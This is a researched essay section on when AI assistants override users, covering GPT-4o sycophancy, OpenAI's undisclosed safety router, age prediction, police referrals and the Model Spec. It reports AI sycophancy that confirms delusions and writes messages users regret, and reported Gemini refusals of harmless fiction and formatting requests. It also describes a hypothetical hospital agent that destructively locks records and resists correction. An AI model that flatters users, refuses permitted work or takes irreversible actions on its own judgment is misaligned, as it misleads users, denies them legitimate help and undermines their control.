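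GPT-4o itself stayed available much longer than the April update. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew it in February 2026, six months after it had first planned to, and that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from PCWPlus, says that as of October 2026 OpenAI was still working on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when it should.

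### Ratings of potentially harmful conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader picture of what users approve of. The researchers analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, lead her to value judgments that weren't her own, or lead her to act against her values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or what she did next.

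To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out those where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a severe case of distorted beliefs, for example, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot. In some cases involving actions, Claude wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

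On a test set, over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, since rating a severe case "moderate" would still count. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The rates are therefore approximate.

To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for the whole sample:

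| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential, all conversations | Approval when potential was moderate or severe | Approval when there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare, but milder ones occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

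Approval was lower when users seemed to have noticed the problem. People who had sent messages written by Claude sometimes came back to say that they should have trusted their own intuition, and they tended to rate those conversations poorly. People who had adopted false beliefs mostly still held them and gave good ratings. If a company asked users a week later how things had turned out, it would hear about many regretted messages, but it would not learn of the problem from a user who still wrongly believed that her manager was plotting against her.

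The published rates imply that about one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs contained signs that this had happened. For actions, the figure was about one in fifty. These rates don't count the people harmed, and the real shares are probably higher, because people who regret a message may never mention it to Claude. Even if regretted actions were ten times as common as the transcripts indicate, they would follow only about 20 percent of these conversations, so an assistant that overrode everyone in this group would fall far short of the 80 percent threshold in the resignation letter example.

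Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated different answers. Anthropic notes that people are more likely to rate conversations that seem especially good or bad. Some users may have given high ratings because they wanted a firm opinion and got one, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a lasting desire to defer. The study also covers only one company's assistant and treats each conversation separately, so it doesn't track users over time.

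Claude usually didn't override people in these cases either. Anthropic points out that users asked questions such as "what should I do?" and Claude answered. Declining to answer would come closer to an override. OpenAI has chosen that approach for some personal decisions, and says that ChatGPT shouldn't answer "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help the user think it through.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers would favor these conversations as users seemed to. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit disempowering responses, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering answers among those selected changed little as the sets grew. Users' ratings seemed to favor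 such answers, but the preference model neither favored nor penalized them much.

### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

Social media companies have long faced a similar choice between what people do and what they say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the two for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the person was to engage with them, for example by replying. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked the person whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

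Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the newest tweets first. But when asked, participants rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets it chose also contained more anger and more hostility toward political opponents, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Neither time spent nor the average rating showed users' dissatisfaction with the political tweets.

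Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline from the tweets each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. This timeline may not serve people well if, on reflection, they want to understand their opponents. The researchers got a better result by breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favor of the less hostile one, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

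The simulation used only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already chosen for engagement. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The study also covered only one moment, so it can't show whether people would have been happier after months with a different timeline.

On Twitter, asking people directly revealed a problem that their behavior had hidden. With the GPT-4o update, both direct ratings and return visits were misleading. The value of asking people therefore depends on what they can judge when they answer. A reader can tell at once that a tweet is unpleasant, but a user may take weeks to find out that praise for her business plan was undeserved.

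### When feedback was right

Feedback also helped end the GPT-4o episode. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT's most vocal users complained immediately after the release. These users were not a representative sample, so their complaints could not reliably show how many people were unhappy. But OpenAI mainly needed to learn that the problem existed, and the complaints described it in a way that a thumbs-up rate could not.

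In one experiment, users rated the less sycophantic of two assistants higher. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after chatting with a standard AI, or after chatting with a version prompted to be more sycophantic.

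The standard AI was already sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for a participant's initial view than against it. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, compared with people who decided alone. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82 percent had expected it to push participants further apart. It also made people somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people mostly expect some flattery and allow for it, but still learn from the information in the answers.

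The more sycophantic version did less to bring people together. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. A company that pooled these ratings to choose between the two would have picked the less sycophantic one. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, they found no trend toward more sycophancy over time, so competition for users' approval hasn't clearly made assistants more flattering.

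These results are compatible with what happened to GPT-4o. The more sycophantic version in the experiment was much more flattering than models on the market, and Conlon and Schwardmann think that existing models may already be close to the level users like best. If so, ratings could rise as a reserved assistant becomes warmer and fall once the flattery becomes obvious. Ratings may also have worked better here because participants had little emotional stake in most of the tasks, whereas people asking Claude whether a partner had treated them badly had more reason to want agreement.

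## Errors and corrections in overrides that assistants already make

When few users need an intervention, most of the users an assistant overrides won't need it, even if its detector is accurate. This is true whether a company has 5,000 users or 500 million, though the larger company wrongs many more people. Companies publish little about such errors, and outsiders usually learn of them from complaints or after a disaster. A wrong override does much less harm if users know about it and can switch it off.

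### Why most flags for a rare condition are wrong

Suppose an assistant has 500 million users, and 0.1 percent of them, or 500,000 people, are in a crisis that calls for intervention. A detector flags 90 percent of these people and 1 percent of everyone else. The assistant then makes 450,000 correct interventions and about 5 million wrong ones, so only about 8 percent of the flags are right.

Among 5,000 users, five would need help. The detector would catch four or five of them and wrongly flag about 50 others, so again about 8 percent of the flags would be right. If q is the share of users who need help, r the share of those the detector catches, and f the share of other users it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

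rq / (rq + f(1 − q)).

The number of users isn't in the formula, but the rarity of the condition makes a big difference. The same detector gives these results:

| Users who need the intervention | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |

If an assistant relies on the flag alone, this share is its confidence that an override is right. At 8 percent, an override is worthwhile only if the good done by a right one is at least 11 times the harm done by a wrong one. Showing someone a crisis hotline number may well meet that condition. Refusing to send a resignation letter requires 80 percent confidence, so the flag alone does not justify it. To reach that level, the detector's rate of wrong flags would have to fall from one user in 100 to about one in 4,400.

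Scale makes a crisis detector easier to test. With five true cases, a company can hardly tell whether the detector catches 90 percent of them or 50 percent. With 500,000, it can measure the rate precisely, but only if it can find out who was really in crisis.

### Moving sensitive conversations to another model

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of a crisis in a given week. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, while about 0.15 percent had conversations that explicitly indicated suicidal planning or intent. Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT also appeared in 0.15 percent, and some people belonged to more than one group.

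OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change these estimates significantly. In a footnote, it compared its detector to a test for a rare disease, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is highly accurate. OpenAI accepted some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but didn't publish the number of false positives.

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported on September 2 that, in response, OpenAI said it was starting to move some conversations to a different model when it detected signs such as "acute distress". The new model would reason before answering and, according to OpenAI, apply safety guidelines more consistently.

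Later that month, users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that another model was sometimes answering them. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a reconstruction of events by the user lex-au, dates the discovery to September 27. The next day, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. He said the system might switch models when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The routing applied to each message separately, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

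This was an override because OpenAI replaced the model a user had chosen with one it thought was better for her. It also applied much more broadly than users had reason to expect. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that Turley had extended the trigger from acute distress to any sensitive or emotional conversation. Suppose one conversation in 20 is emotional and one in 1,000 involves a crisis. Even if the router catches every crisis, only 2 percent of the conversations it moves will involve one. OpenAI could reply that the stricter model also gives better answers to people who are merely sad, in which case many of the other switches weren't mistakes.

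Some evidence suggests that the switch helps people in crisis. In OpenAI's tests, clinicians found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39 percent fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about severe mental illness, and 52 percent fewer in those about self-harm and suicide. We can learn little from these conversations about the user who wanted help with a sad short story and got a more cautious model. The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so the error rate depends partly on which clinicians OpenAI asks.

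Users complained mainly about the secrecy and the lack of choice. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, they couldn't disable the switching or easily see when it happened. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a paying subscriber objected to being unable to keep a chat on GPT-4o. Support staff had explained the test, but the subscriber still suspected a bug.

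Because the router acts on one message at a time, a wrong switch usually does little lasting harm. The user can ask again, and her next message may go to the model she chose. But if the router fails to switch models for a suicidal user, she could die. Routing may therefore be worthwhile even if only a few percent of switches are right. That argument doesn't justify hiding the switches from users, since a short notice would have little downside and would let them report mistakes.

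### Guessing who is under 18

On January 20, 2026, OpenAI began using a model to estimate which ChatGPT users are under 18. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the signals the model uses, including account age, the times of day someone is active and the age the user has given. If the estimate suggests that a user is a minor, ChatGPT reduces content such as graphic violence and romantic or violent role play. OpenAI also applies these restrictions when it isn't confident about a user's age.

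Mill excluded children from his objection to paternalism, so restricting a 14-year-old's account raises few of the problems discussed here. But when the model mistakes an adult for a child, OpenAI overrides someone who should be free to choose.

OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages has a published error rate only for minors it classifies as adults. In March 2026, The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had misclassified about 12 percent of minors this way. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million people. OpenAI had postponed a planned "adult mode" with erotic content, where this mistake would have mattered more.

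Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many adults ChatGPT misclassifies as minors. At the same error rate, though, its age flags would be right more often than its crisis flags, because minors are much more common than users in crisis. If ChatGPT has 800 million adult users and misclassifies 5 percent of them, it would wrongly restrict 40 million adults. If it also correctly restricted 88 million minors, 69 percent of its age flags would be right. With the same 5 percent error rate in crisis detection, fewer than 2 percent of flags would be right.

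Adults discovered these mistakes when ChatGPT began treating them as teenagers. They can correct the error by sending a selfie or government ID to Persona, an outside verification company. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* found that many objected more to giving up further personal details because a chatbot had misjudged their age than to the extra step. OpenAI had anticipated this objection, and 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes it as calling the checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthy tradeoff.

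The process is more open than the safety router was. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that anyone moved into the teen version by a new estimate gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days, and OpenAI stops estimating the age of anyone who has verified it. In its January announcement, OpenAI promised that misclassified users would always have a fast, simple way to restore full access. The help page says that adults moved by a new estimate can verify their age at any time, but that availability otherwise varies by account.

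Verification restores an adult's access, but it doesn't make up for the time she lost or undo her disclosure to Persona. An adult who refuses to verify stays in the teen version, and OpenAI never learns that it was wrong about her. If it counted only the adults who verified, it would undercount its false positives.

OpenAI would have even more trouble finding the minors it had missed. According to its *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the teenager, not a parent, can complete verification. A 15-year-old with an adult account has little reason to verify their age. Complaints will therefore come mostly from adults, even if missed minors are the bigger problem.

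Correctly identifying a user as a teenager doesn't guarantee that the restrictions will help either. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the nonprofit Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas of the teen version of ChatGPT. If the restrictions protect teenagers less than OpenAI expects, the gain from a correct override (G) is smaller, and OpenAI needs more confidence to justify restricting anyone.

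### Police referrals and other ways of protecting third parties

Reporting a user to the police because he may attack someone protects other people, so it isn't paternalistic and matters here only as evidence about errors. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that OpenAI treated suicidal users differently, giving them hotline numbers and, out of respect for their privacy, not automatically telling the police.

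Under a 2025 rule quoted by Futurism, OpenAI might contact the police if human reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm" to others. In June 2025, an automated system flagged an account, which reviewers banned but didn't report to the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) says police alleged in February 2026 that the account's 18-year-old owner had killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

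In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that the reviewers hadn't seen credible and imminent planning. She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that a user doesn't have to mention a target, a method and a time, and that it would now refer the account to the police. OpenAI found the attacker's second account only after the police released the attacker's name.

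By April, OpenAI's published rule was to notify police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk to others. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag an account, trained staff then read the conversation in context, and the most serious cases go to a deeper investigation.

Adding review stages can greatly reduce false positives. The detector described earlier produced 450,000 right flags and 5 million wrong ones. If reviewers keep 90 percent of the right flags and 5 percent of the wrong ones, the share that is right rises from 8 to 62 percent. A second review of the same quality raises it to 97 percent, if the two reviews make independent mistakes. But each stage also loses some real cases, so after two reviews the system catches 73 percent of them instead of 90. The Tumbler Ridge account was lost this way, at a later stage,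 after the automated system had found it.

Review is also slow. At five minutes each, 5.4 million flags would take about 450,000 hours to review. A company can review a few serious cases this way, but an assistant that has to decide in seconds whether to send a letter can't wait for a review.

The missed threat in the Tumbler Ridge case had terrible consequences, but the case can't show where the threshold for reporting users should have been. Judging that requires knowing how many other accounts looked equally worrying and led to nothing. Public pressure is likely to lower the threshold, because a missed attacker becomes international news while a wrongly reported user may never tell anyone.

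OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company didn't say how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Even if 200 referrals were all mistaken, they would affect only one in 2.5 million people among 500 million users. The false-positive rate across users can therefore be tiny even when every referral is wrong, so a useful report would have to give the share of referrals that proved right. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but hasn't committed to publishing that share.

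One referral shows how much harm an error could do. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says investigators received his questions but not ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have been right, but if it was wrong, OpenAI could reinstate his account on appeal but could not undo his detention.

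OpenAI has also introduced limits that don't depend on a judgment about the user. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. Such a rule removes the risk of misjudging a historian as an attacker, but it does so by restricting all historians, much like the certificates for buying poison that Mill rejected.

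In the same announcement, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat if someone seems fixated on violence, and that the company might pause an account after several such chats. Whether repeated flags are good evidence depends on the kind of error the detector makes. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of chats at random, the chance of three wrong flags in three chats is one in a million. But if it systematically misreads crime novelists and flags half their chats, the chance for a novelist is one in eight, so the second and third flags add much less evidence than they appear to.

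### A reported tightening of Gemini's filters

Google may have tightened its Gemini assistant's filters for everyone at once, but the evidence is weak. According to The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), users noticed more refusals after an app update around August 26, 2026. The release notes mentioned only improvements from Google's models. Users said Gemini blocked fiction that mentioned blood, sometimes suggesting a crisis helpline instead, and treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk.

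The article relies on forum posts and an app-tracking site and cites no confirmation from Google. It also dates one of its main pieces of evidence to both August 9 and September 9. The app's Play Store rating reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars, but the reviews don't establish that a change to the filters caused the drop. Like the complaints about GPT-4o, they also can't show how common a problem is.

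If the reports are accurate, some refusals were paternalistic, such as suggesting that a writer step away from the screen, while others, such as blocking a supposed security attack, may protect other people. With either kind, some users reported that one flagged message could delete a whole conversation. Google could loosen the filter the next day, but that would not recover the lost work. A filter that only paused the chat would have left the work intact.

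### Which rules users can change

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) aims to maximize users' autonomy as far as is "safe and feasible". It gives every instruction one of five levels of authority:

| Level | What it contains | Can a user change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules, mostly against serious harm | No |
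| System | OpenAI's rules that may vary by product or user's age | No |
| Developer | Instructions from companies that build on the model | No |
| User | Defaults such as objectivity | Yes, by asking explicitly |
| Guideline | Defaults such as tone and style | Yes, even by implication |

OpenAI says it puts as many instructions as possible at the lowest level "to maximally empower end users and avoid being paternalistic". For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate doesn't also have to ask it to swear.

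The document treats a large number of users as a reason to have some fixed rules and a reason to have few. As background to its rules against harm, OpenAI says that any system serving hundreds of millions of people carries risks. It also expects AI to become as basic as internet infrastructure, and says it therefore imposes fixed rules only when it considers them necessary for the broad range of people affected. The document's five levels determine who may change a rule, not how confident the model must be before applying it.

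OpenAI has revised the document since then. Curry (2025), in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, reports a December 2025 update for users under 18. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI explains that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation, and that some unusual cases appear only at scale. It also says that if its models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions very broadly.

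When a model acts for a user, the guidance favors reversible actions. The October version calls for extra care with steps that may be difficult or impossible to undo, such as sending an email. This supports asking a user to confirm before the model sends her resignation letter, but it doesn't obviously support refusing once she has confirmed.

The March post says the Model Spec describes only the model, while the product also includes monitoring and enforcement. The safety router and age prediction operate largely outside the model's choice of words. A model could therefore follow a user's instructions closely, and OpenAI could still switch her to a different one. The October version commits OpenAI to being open about significant changes to how its models behave, and notifying users of each switch would be one way to honor that.

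### Making a wrong override cheaper

A company can reduce the harm from errors without improving its detector. In the resignation letter example, a right refusal gains 2 units and a wrong one loses 8. Suppose a warning would stop 30 percent of the users who would regret sending the letter and cause everyone else 0.02 units of annoyance. Holding the letter with a "send anyway" button would stop 60 percent and cause the others 0.08 units of annoyance. Suppose also that if the assistant refuses without telling the user, a wrong refusal loses 12 units instead of 8, because the user finds out too late to send the letter another way.

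| Action | Threshold | Expected benefit at 8% confidence | Expected benefit at 85% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn, then send | 3% | +0.03 | +0.51 |
| Hold, with a "send anyway" button | 6% | +0.02 | +1.01 |
| Refuse and tell her | 80% | −7.20 | +0.50 |
| Refuse without telling her | 86% | −10.88 | −0.10 |

At 85 percent confidence, refusing is better than simply sending the letter, but holding it with a button is twice as good. With these numbers, the company should warn when its confidence is between 3 and 9 percent, hold the letter with a button between 9 and 91 percent, and refuse only above 91 percent. A company that compares refusal only with full compliance will refuse too often.

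At 8 percent confidence, a user sees more than 11 unnecessary warnings for each useful one and may stop reading them, an effect the table leaves out. If warnings then stopped only 10 percent of regrettable letters, the confidence needed to justify a warning would rise to 9 percent, and warning at 8 percent would no longer be worthwhile.

Telling users about an override also helps the company find its mistakes, because people can't report something they don't know happened. Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons protect third parties, but their design would suit paternalistic overrides too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how users who have opted in are automatically switched to another model after a block. For its Fable models, Anthropic also asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and says it uses the reports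 to narrow the safeguards. The reports help show what kinds of mistakes occur, but the company would need something like a holdout group to learn how well users would have done without the safeguard.

An AI agent can do more damage than a chatbot when it refuses. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) argues that an agent should stop, tell the user, and leave any further action to the company that provides it. In one of the post's examples, a hospital's agent mistakes routine maintenance for an attack and locks the medical records. Because attackers would also argue with a refusal, companies train models to stand firm, so the staff might be unable to talk the agent out of its mistake. An attacker could also plant a file that makes an innocent user look dangerous. Futurism raised a similar worry that someone could get an enemy referred to the police by impersonating them and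 making threats to ChatGPT.

Some designs let the user decide in advance when the assistant may intervene. OpenAI offers adults optional safety settings, and in April 2026 it announced a feature for naming a trusted contact whom OpenAI could notify if the user seemed to need support. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users set for its always-on agents, called dots, and a separate check before an agent acts.

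Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that AI companies should give users control and, where they can't, at least be transparent. Control is hardest to offer in a crisis. If ChatGPT let everyone turn off crisis routing, which moves users to a more cautious model, most people moved by mistake could fix the error in seconds, but someone in a manic episode might turn it off too. One compromise would be to let users turn it off at any time but delay the change until the next day. A novelist moved by mistake would be stuck with the more cautious model for one evening, while someone in crisis would stay protected overnight.
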